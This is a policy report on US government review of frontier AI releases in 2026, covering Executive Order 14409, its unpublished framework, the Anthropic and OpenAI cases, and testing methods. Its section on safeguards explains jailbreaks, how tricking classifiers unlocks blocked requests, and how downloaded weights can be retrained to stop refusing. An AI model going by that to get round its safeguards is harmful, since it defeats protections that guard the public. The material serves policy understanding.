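# Government review of frontier AI releases and limits on developers' foreign ties

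## What governments can control when an AI model is released

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead and says Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also build such models. Until 2026 these companies mostly decided for themselves when to release a model and to whom. That year governments, above all the US government, began to share in the decision. US officials asked developers to hold back launches, objected to a particular foreign user, and in June forced a model off the market three days after Anthropic launched it.

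How much a government can do depends mostly on where the model's weights are. Weights are the learned numbers that, together with the model's architecture, make up a working model. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Most leading developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets users send prompts and receive answers over the internet without holding the weights.

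### The stages of a release

A model on its way to the public can pass through six stages.

| Stage | Who can use the model | What a government can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Finished training | The developer's staff | Ask what the model can do; help protect the weights from theft |
| Testing | Staff and invited testers, some of them officials | Measure dangerous abilities; press for stronger safeguards or a delay |
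| Selected partners | Organisations the developer has picked | Propose names, or object to them |
| Paid API access | Paying customers | Have the developer drop a customer, a country or the whole model |
| General access | Anyone with an account | The same, at the cost of cutting off far more people |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with a copy | Press websites to take copies down; prosecute misuse |

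Few models go through all six. Google gave outside users no access to its Flamingo model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science, guided by more than 100 experts. Anthropic opened its Fable 5 model to API customers and ordinary subscribers on the same day.

In the early stages, a government's main problem is finding out that a model exists and what it can do. Unless a law compels disclosure, it depends on the developer for both. In return, it can offer classified intelligence, which developers cannot otherwise access, about who might try to steal their weights. A thief could strip the safeguards from a stolen model without the legal or commercial worries that restrain a company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025.

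A developer that serves a model over the internet can monitor traffic, tighten safeguards, close accounts or shut the model down. A government with authority over the developer can exercise these powers through it, but the measures can affect more people than the government targets. When the US government barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models on 12 June, the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

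These controls end once the developer publishes the weights. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but a determined person can find the model rehosted elsewhere or keep it on a private disk. The developer also cannot fix a flaw for everyone, because nobody has to install the new version. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore stresses the choice of release channel beforehand, including staged release, in which developers and defenders monitor uptake as access widens. It also describes ways to trace which base model a variant descends from, and to watermark weights so that investigators can recognise a copy, though neither method removes the copies it finds. Developers can have little time to reconsider before publication. According to Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), Moonshot AI began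 serving its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, so the company had eleven days in which it could still have withdrawn the model.

Even if a government controls one model, other developers can release models with the same capabilities. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. If the gap stays that small, restricting a closed model delays wider access to its capabilities by some months, and the question is who should go without them during that time.

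Commey treats this as a race to get an adequate substitute for a restricted model. Sophisticated attackers get one through theft, a rival's release or their own work after a random time $T_S$, and ordinary defenders get one after $T_D$. Both times follow exponential distributions, with rates $\lambda_S$ and $\lambda_D$, so the average wait is one divided by the rate. Commey assumes baseline rates of 0.95 and 0.70 a year, or average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. With later years discounted, restriction gives attackers more time with the capability than it gives defenders whenever $\lambda_S > \lambda_D$. Release is still not necessarily the better policy, because an open release cannot be undone and gives nearly the full capability to opportunists who would never have found a substitute.

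The model is most useful on the selected-partner stage. A head start for defenders works only if they finish putting protection in place, at time $T_P$, before attackers have a substitute and before the public release at time $\tau$:

$$T_P < \min(T_S, \tau)$$

Suppose a partner needs three months on average to patch, again with an exponential spread, and the head start also lasts three months. At the baseline rate for attackers, the partner has about a 57 per cent chance of finishing in time. So it matters which partners are chosen and how quickly each can patch.

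### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Safeguards are measures that keep a model from helping with harmful requests. Developers train the model to decline these requests and add classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and intervene when something looks dangerous. Developers also search past traffic for patterns of misuse, but they cannot see the traffic once people run a downloaded copy on their own machines. They can publish a classifier alongside the weights, which the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* counts among best practices, but they cannot make anyone run it. Users with a downloaded copy can also retrain the model to stop refusing.

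A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. It is universal if it works across a wide range of requests, and narrow if it works only in particular cases. The difference is important in the disputes of 2026 because Anthropic holds that no developer can currently rule out jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the aim as making most jailbreaks narrow and universal ones very difficult to find, with monitoring to catch what gets through.

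A narrow jailbreak can be harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. Someone who tricks the classifier may get answers only to requests within this margin, which would have hurt nobody. Other narrow jailbreaks unlock one specific harmful behaviour. With a wider margin, the model also turns away more honest programmers. This is a sensible way to sort jailbreaks, but Anthropic has a product to defend, and the industry has no agreed severity scale that a government could use to check the company's sorting.

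### Mythos, Fable and the events of 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because it could find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic offered the model only through Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos models to secure their software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, along with more than 40 other organisations, and reports that the model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

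A developer that calls its own product too dangerous to sell invites some suspicion. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review distinguished between two skills an attacker needs, finding a weakness in code and exploiting it. Exploiting a weakness means working out the exact input that crashes the program or lets an intruder run commands.

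Mythos Preview was a real jump in exploitation ability. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, also reports a significant improvement on multi-stage simulated attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on one simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had ever completed it.

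The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Newly recorded serious vulnerabilities across 21 notable organisations were 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had put up to 100 million dollars of free usage into the programme, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. It still concluded overall that wide access to such a model would force defenders to patch much faster.

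Anthropic still wanted to sell the capability widely. On 2 June it wrote that general release would need highly robust safeguards, and that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built them yet. A week later it launched two products and said its new safeguards were robust enough. Both products run on the same underlying model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also reported. Anthropic gave Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, and released Claude Fable 5 to everyone with classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another on its answers). When a classifier flags a request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said this happens in fewer than 5 per cent of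 sessions. It also began keeping all traffic on both models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

This arrangement makes it awkward for a government to approve or forbid "the model". Fable 5 is Mythos 5 behind a filter, so an official who trusts the filter would see a fairly ordinary commercial product, while one who thinks the filter is unreliable would see a public release of Mythos 5. Anthropic also planned a third version for biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity safeguards on.

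The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) lists Mythos, announced in April, among the motives for Executive Order 14409, which on 2 June set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. The worry was that a model that could help a bank or a hospital patch its systems would also help a criminal shut them down.

Several US bodies were involved in what followed. The Commerce Department oversees trade, and its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls on civilian goods and technology with military uses. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in Commerce, tests models under agreements with developers. The National Security Agency (NSA) handles electronic intelligence and has a cybersecurity arm. It decides which models fall under the June order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation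 and Security*, 2026). The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, advises on cybersecurity policy. The Defense Department, or Pentagon, buys AI for the armed forces and can shut a supplier out of some of that work. It has also used the name Department of War since September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Treasury has a large role too. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported a deepening clash between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, who thought the Treasury had become too involved.

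### Kinds of foreign tie

Much of the conflict in 2026 concerned foreigners, who can have several different relationships with a developer. The broadest is as customers, and restricting them reduces the developer's sales. The order of 12 June covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, whatever they used the model for. It also covered employees, so Anthropic had to keep its own foreign staff away from models they may have helped build. Restricting employees in this way can slow a developer's research.

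Glasswing partners are a smaller group, and they use a model with some safeguards lifted, so their own connections come under scrutiny. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* relays a report that the White House had SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, removed from the programme over alleged ties to China. The objection was to an indirect foreign tie, between an allied country's company and China.

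SK Telecom also invested 100 million dollars in Anthropic in 2023, according to WIRED's *The Korean telecom giant at the center of Anthropic's Mythos controversy*. A shareholding may bring influence, but it does not by itself let anyone use a model, and the White House request was about use.

A foreign government can also get early access to a model, as UK AISI did when it helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The White House has not published the US review framework, so it is unclear whether the framework now forbids such sharing. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists this question as unresolved.

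Finally, governments can base controls on the developer's own nationality. The Pentagon can designate a supplier a supply-chain risk if it finds that the supplier's products endanger government systems. This designation normally falls on Chinese and Russian firms, according to Semafor's *Anthropic sues the Pentagon over supply chain risk designation* (2026). In early 2026 the Pentagon applied it to Anthropic, an American company, after a dispute over military uses of its models, so the designation evidently doesn't require a foreign tie.

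### Main events from April 2026

- 7 April: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and restricts it to Project Glasswing.
- 2 June: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409; Anthropic adds about 150 organisations to Glasswing.
- Early June: Anthropic ends SK Telecom's access to Mythos at the White House's request.
- 9 June: Anthropic launches Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for selected partners.
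- 12 June: The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switches them off worldwide.
- 26 June: The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI, at the government's request, limits GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners.
- 30 June: The government lifts the export controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day.
- 8 July: Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.
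- 27 July: Moonshot AI publishes the weights of Kimi K3.
- August: The White House completes its review framework but does not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports the following month.
- 13 October: The framework is still unpublished when Conner writes about it.

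## Testing before release in the United States

In August 2024, nearly two years before Executive Order 14409, the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their frontier models. The companies would give the office access to major new models before and after release. The office planned to suggest ways to make the models safer and to work with the companies on measuring risk. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency that houses CAISI, described the agreements as collaboration and mentioned no power to delay a launch. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that on 5 May 2026 Commerce announced new agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI.

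This arrangement puts little burden on a developer. The developer gives up some secrecy and staff time, gets a second assessment of its model from government testers, and still chooses when to release it.

By May some officials wanted to go further, with a system that would give the government first access to new models but no power to block their release, according to a New York Times report that Axios relayed. The White House had already briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans. Its cyber office was also working on a separate scheme that would require the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments deployed them. President Trump abandoned a draft order that month. The draft gave the government 90 days with a model, and the version he signed on 2 June cut this to 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking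 30-day government access to frontier models*.

### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

Section 3 of the order, which the Federal Register printed in full, covers the review of frontier models. It gave three officials 60 days to build a test and a voluntary procedure around it. The officials were the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (acting through the NSA) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA, which helps defend civilian government networks).

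The test is a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities", a fixed set of tasks that lets testers score different models in the same way. The officials also had to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but a developer has no right to see the tasks or the threshold.

Only cyber ability counts towards this threshold. A model could give dangerous help to someone making a pathogen and still fall outside the definition if its hacking ability were mediocre. This boundary makes sense for an order that officials wrote in response to Mythos, but it is strange for a general review of frontier AI.

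The procedure around the test has three parts, all of them things a developer may do:

- Ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model. The NSA director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA. The order sets no deadline for the answer.
- Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". The order requires rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure.
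- Work with the government to choose the trusted partners, meaning organisations that get the model early so that they can secure critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are a maximum, counted back from the release to partners. Press accounts often count back from the public launch instead, as *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* does (Forlini, 2026). If a developer planned to release a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the text would let the government have it from 1 September, two months before the public. Officials help choose which partners get early access, but nothing in the text gives the government a role in the later release to the public.

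The order is vaguer about who does the testing. The access goes to "the Federal Government", and section 3 assigns no agency to run the 30-day review. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, stressed that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, makes the final decision on which models are covered. NIST's only role is as the channel through which officials consult the Commerce Secretary. The order does not mention CAISI, the office that already had testing agreements with the main developers.

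The administration relies on Section 3(c) when it calls the scheme voluntary. The clause provides that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. So the order creates no duty to submit a model and no penalty for launching without review.

The clause, however, limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5(a) expressly preserves their powers under other laws. The Commerce Department was therefore not obviously breaking section 3(c) when it used export controls against Anthropic ten days later, whatever one thinks of the export law. Under section 5(c), the order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court against the government, so a developer that officials kept waiting for 60 days could not sue for breach of the 30-day limit.

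### GPT-5.6

The first well-documented use of the new approach was with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which was ready to launch in late June, about five weeks before officials finished writing the framework.

Before launch, OpenAI showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and the government then asked it to start with a more limited release. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a preview to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. GPT-5.6 reached the public the next day, according to Forlini.

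Accounts differ on how much say the government had over the partners. OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the geopolitical analysis firm Stratfor, describes them as entities vetted by the federal government and the request as pressure. Later evidence favours Stratfor's account. In a lawsuit over the framework, the government listed 28 messages to AI labs that identified partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest is dated 25 June, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). That was the day before the GPT-5.6 preview, but also the day before the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, so the message may concern Anthropic rather than OpenAI.

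The government's early access to the model and its interest in the partners both match section 3(b) of the order, though nobody has published how long officials had the model before 26 June. The order has no provision for the go-ahead of 8 July, since it gives officials no role in the move from partner access to public release.

The 12-day delay was short for the order's stated purpose for early access, which is to let defenders get ahead. Under the same assumptions as before, Commey's model of head starts gives a partner only about a 13 per cent chance of finishing within the 13 days between preview and public launch, against 57 per cent with a three-month head start. Partners who only needed to fix their worst flaws would do better, and some may have begun with earlier models. Still, the delay makes more sense as time for the government to decide than as time for hospitals and banks to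 patch.

The 12-day wait was also too short to do, by itself, the harm Stratfor warned of on 30 June, when it said the new limits threatened to slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. But a developer cannot easily plan around a wait of unknown length, and on 26 June Altman could only promise general availability as fast as possible.

### The framework of August 2026

The order's 60-day deadline passed on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline", as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported, but the White House would not describe its contents or say who had seen it. On 4 August staff briefed invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The order had called for officials to design the framework "with AI developers", but Anthropic, OpenAI,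 Google and Meta had not seen the details before the briefing, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

At the meeting, the companies learned that the framework's text would stay private. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) first reported this and noted that the order does not require publication. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that officials also told the companies to expect a public event promoting the framework later that month.

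Most of what outsiders know comes from people who were at the meeting or heard about it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) has the most complete leaked account. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) adds what officials were considering on open models. Nolan spoke to a source familiar with the briefing for *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). The table sorts the main points by how well they are supported.

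| Question | Best available answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| What is the document? | "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", seven pages, 31 July 2026 | Official index, as described by Bot Mutiny |
| Which models does it cover? | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without a clear definition of either | Leak (Axios) |
| What about open models? | Exempt for now; officials are considering adding them | Leak (Axios, Mitchell) |
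| Who decides that a model is covered? | The NSA director | Official text (Federal Register) |
| Who carries out the review? | Officials from several offices, with no single agency in charge | Leak (Axios) |
| How long can it last? | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Official text (Federal Register) |
| Which version should a developer submit? | One as close to public release as possible | Leak (Axios) |
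| How must the model be kept? | In a high-security environment, with detailed logs and limits on employees' access | Leak (Axios) |
| Does the review restrict the developer's own staff? | Possibly | Inference (Nolan) |
| Who knows the contents? | The officials involved and the companies they briefed | Inference from the leaks |
| Can foreign governments be trusted partners? | Unknown | No official answer |

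The limit on employees is the most consequential item if Nolan has read it correctly. Developers use their best models internally, often for months before launch, and most proposals for regulating AI barely address that period. A rule that kept a company's own engineers off a model for 30 days would restrict that use. But the leaked sentence does not specify whose employees it means, and it seems at least as likely to mean the government's. The order calls for insider-risk protection when the government has access to a model, and secure storage with a log of every visitor would fit the aim of stopping government staff from leaking or misusing it.

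Testers who receive nearly finished models can examine roughly what the public will use, including the safeguards. But if they find a serious problem, the company has already planned its launch and has a strong incentive to argue for a quick patch.

The text is seven pages long and does not define its two main terms, so it must leave most decisions to whoever applies it. Mitchell reported that some companies at the meeting complained that they had little guidance, while others thought this natural for a framework that will change with the technology. Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, told Mitchell that nobody has a good understanding of what puts a model "in the penalty box".

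### The attempt to get it published

On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It sued on 1 September for the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind the scheme, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). At first the government seemed to cooperate. By mid-September it had handed over 132 pages of records, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), by the AI critic Gary Marcus. The two sides also agreed on a narrower request.

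On 30 October the government refused the narrower request outright. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite the September agreement. According to Bot Mutiny, the government's letter covers 30 records totaling 60 pages, and the government argues that the law exempts every page. Its grounds include national security, confidential business information, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privacy of presidential and legal advice. In the letter, the government wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". As of early November, no court was known to have ruled on these claims.

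The index that came with the refusal lists 30 records, 28 of which are messages to AI labs about cleared partners, dated from 25 June to 17 September. The government says it is withholding these messages because it derived the partners from confidential customer lists that the National Cyber Director's office had received. So developers have been sending in customer lists, and officials have been replying with the names of the customers allowed early access.

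Another record is a 24 May draft of the executive order, with a discussion of legal authority. It is the only record the government cites on the framework's legal basis. This does not prove that no better legal analysis exists, because the search covered the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, BIS and the Treasury, but not the NSA or CISA, which both helped write the framework.

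By early December 2026 the White House had neither published the framework nor announced any change to it. In a separate White House initiative, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in late September after a meeting with Trump, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The commitment covers independent audits and internal controls. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies accepted in December. By 31 December each company is to have an internal team monitoring model safety, an external auditor under contract and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of independent board members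 to review compliance.

These promises are also voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Unlike under the June order, the company hires the auditor, and the audit need not come before any particular release. A developer could therefore keep every promise in the accord without ever showing the government an unreleased model.

### Later models

It is less clear how the government handled models after GPT-5.6. Google announced on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, and Forlini, who reports this, mentions no request to narrow or delay the launch. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had become available again only after the company worked with the government on their security, but that review came after launch and under export controls.

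OpenAI released Astra after officials had finished the framework. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, lists Astra's release among the reasons pressure to publish the framework grew in early September. The government's index shows that officials were still clearing partners for a covered model around that time, but it names no lab or model, so it does not show whether the model was Astra. The last message in the index is dated 17 September, so the index provides no evidence about anything OpenAI, Anthropic or Google released later in the autumn.

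Semafor reported before the August briefing that the framework would probably mirror the evaluations already under way. If so, the GPT-5.6 case remains the best guide to how the review works in practice, even though it predates the framework.

### Is this licensing?

Critics on both the left and the right call the arrangement de facto licensing, because it is formally voluntary but developers cannot safely ignore it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, was published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. Its author had argued when Trump signed the order that the voluntary programme was really an involuntary system of preapproval, and now considered the point proved. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Semafor that the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome"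 than its predecessor's policy.

In his article for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, Adam Conner makes the longest case that the government's steps add up to a licence, though he does not claim that any single step created one. In his view, the government sets the standards in secret, has a say in who gets early access, and now tells companies when they may launch. He argues that the export controls on Anthropic gave the government's requests force. OpenAI agreed to a limited preview two weeks after a competitor lost its product, and Conner is certain that OpenAI took note. He also worries that, without public rules, an administration could abuse this power. It could name one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other's, or approve one company's model and delay a competitor's.

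The administration's response rests mostly on the order's text. Section 3(c) disclaims mandatory licensing, section 1 states a policy of not burdening innovation with regulation, and officials have since kept using the word "voluntary". The legal journal Just Security partly supports this position. It argues that the order creates no licensing system and could not lawfully have created one, because the president would need a statute to do so and the order cites none. Courts would quickly stop any attempt to run a permit scheme without a statute.

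The dispute is therefore over what happens to a developer that declines, not over what the order requires. In an ordinary licensing system, a company must apply, an official can refuse, and going ahead without approval brings a penalty. The evidence differs for each of these three features.

Developers have no duty to submit their models for review. Conner can find none in the order, and according to leaks about the framework, submission is the developer's choice. There is also no known case of the government refusing a release. However, the government clearly asked OpenAI to change its launch of GPT-5.6, then clearly approved the release after 12 days. Altman's post leaves little doubt that OpenAI would have launched the model openly without that request.

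Conner's case is weakest where he claims that the administration is punishing companies for not complying with its requests. The controls on Anthropic followed a dispute over security and foreign access to a model already on the market, and nobody has shown that they were punishment for refusing to submit a model for review. No developer is known to have refused a review and suffered for it. Perhaps none has dared to refuse, as Conner would expect, but companies may also see some advantage in taking part. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a source who said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and a company that sells to government agencies can want this without feeling threatened.

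On balance, "de facto licensing" describes June and July 2026 better than "voluntary" does. Two leading developers needed the government's agreement to launch their best models, and one of them had already had its models go offline. It is less certain whether the term describes a lasting system, since that depends on releases about which little is public.

A formal licence would in some ways be easier for a developer to deal with. The law would have to set out criteria and a deadline, and a court could review a refusal. Under the present arrangement, a company that agrees to a request has no decision to challenge, and section 5(c) of the order rules out a suit based on the order itself. This also makes Just Security's argument less reassuring, because courts can strike down a permit requirement that lacks a statute but have much less basis to intervene when a company has agreed to wait.

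The government has a better case for having some kind of test than for this procedure. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order rules out an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves medicines, but builds what such an agency would need, a benchmark that can measure when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. It considers this a sturdier foundation than President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Even Conner accepts that the executive branch may need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he wants Congress to write the rules for such restrictions.

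### Large developers and open models

On 9 September more than two dozen groups asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, and the signatories ranged from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that some parts might need to stay secret. They argued on economic grounds that sharing the framework only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, encourages those companies to shape the rules in their own favour, and entrenches the use of their models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes the same argument.

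In its simple form, the argument overstates how exclusive the talks were. Gold reports that officials generally excluded smaller and open-source companies, but Forlini's sources said a variety of smaller companies attended the August meeting. Nvidia, a leading American developer of open-weight models, also had staff there, and its chief executive had met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before. The framework then exempted open models, which is presumably what Nvidia wanted.

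Some people told Nolan, though, that companies trying to catch up may gain from being left out, because they face fewer regulatory obstacles than the leaders. If a review delays OpenAI by two weeks but doesn't apply to an open-weight competitor, the competitor gains two weeks. Axios' sources said many companies with less advanced systems will probably never meet the threshold anyway.

Open-source developers answered that the review can also work as a seal of approval. A bank choosing between two models might prefer the one the government has examined, and a company that works with open weights does not know whether it could submit a model. This could matter a good deal for sales to banks, hospitals and utilities, the customers that the order is meant to protect. So far, no sales figures support this fear about how customers will behave.

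The secrecy probably does the most harm to a closed developer just below the frontier, which may build a covered model next year but cannot find out how that would affect its launch schedule. A company that officials have not briefed may also decline to take part because it knows too little, a concern that people in the industry raised with Semafor. The government would then miss the chance to examine that company's models.

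The press has reported two explanations for the secrecy. One is national security, and the other is that the document is still changing. Mitchell attributes neither to a named official. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the tests, but none to hide how the programme works. This distinction seems right. A developer that knew the tasks could train a model to score just under the threshold, and an attacker could learn which abilities most worry the NSA. Neither would gain much from knowing how long a review lasts, who conducts it and how a company can object.

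The exemption leaves out open-weight models, for which a check before release matters more than for closed ones because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. This is a larger consequence than any advantage the exemption gives one company over another. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish open-weight models nearly as capable as the best American ones, and a voluntary review in Washington was never likely to attract them. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios, referring to models from Moonshot and Alibaba. Such a review could cover American open-weight developers, and officials told the companies in August that they might yet extend it to them.

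## What testers can establish before a release

Executive Order 14409 uses a benchmark score to decide which models it covers, but that score does not show whether a particular release would be dangerous. To judge that, a reviewer has to find out what the model can do with its safeguards off and how hard the safeguards are to defeat. A model can be dangerous without its safeguards but hard to misuse with them. Fable 5, for example, is Mythos 5 with a filter added, so a reviewer would have to test both the underlying model and the filter.

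Testers have to measure a model's abilities and its safeguards separately, because safeguards can hide what the model is able to do. A model that refuses to attack a practice network scores zero, even if it could have broken in. Testers therefore ask the developer for a version with the safeguards off. To test the safeguards, they need the exact configuration that the public will use.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used both set-ups. To measure American models' abilities for comparison, the office had their system-level safeguards, such as classifiers, switched off. It left on the model-level safeguards, which are refusals trained into the model, so even these scores may be somewhat low. It switched all the safeguards back on for the safeguard tests.

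### Measuring cyber and biological ability

Three weeks after the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2, CAISI published an assessment that described its methods in detail. One of its two main cyber tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The score is the share of 16 milestones it reaches across all the vulnerabilities, from causing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. The other test was a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

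| Model | ExploitBench score (%) | Capture-the-flag challenges solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 |

The margins of error are about 1 point in the first column and 3 in the second. To combine such results, CAISI borrows a method from school testing called item response theory. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance that the model solves the task is

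$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the scores, then rescales them so that a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger should solve it about 91 per cent of the time. On this scale, GLM-5.2's cyber ability was close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

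UK AISI starts in a similar way, with 95 short tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on the expert tier, where no model could complete any task before April 2025. Each task tests one skill in isolation, but a real intrusion combines many skills. The institute therefore built The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Mythos Preview was the first model to take over completely. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16.

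Nobody defends the test network, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly protected company networks once it was inside them. AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, which is what a bank's security team would want to know.

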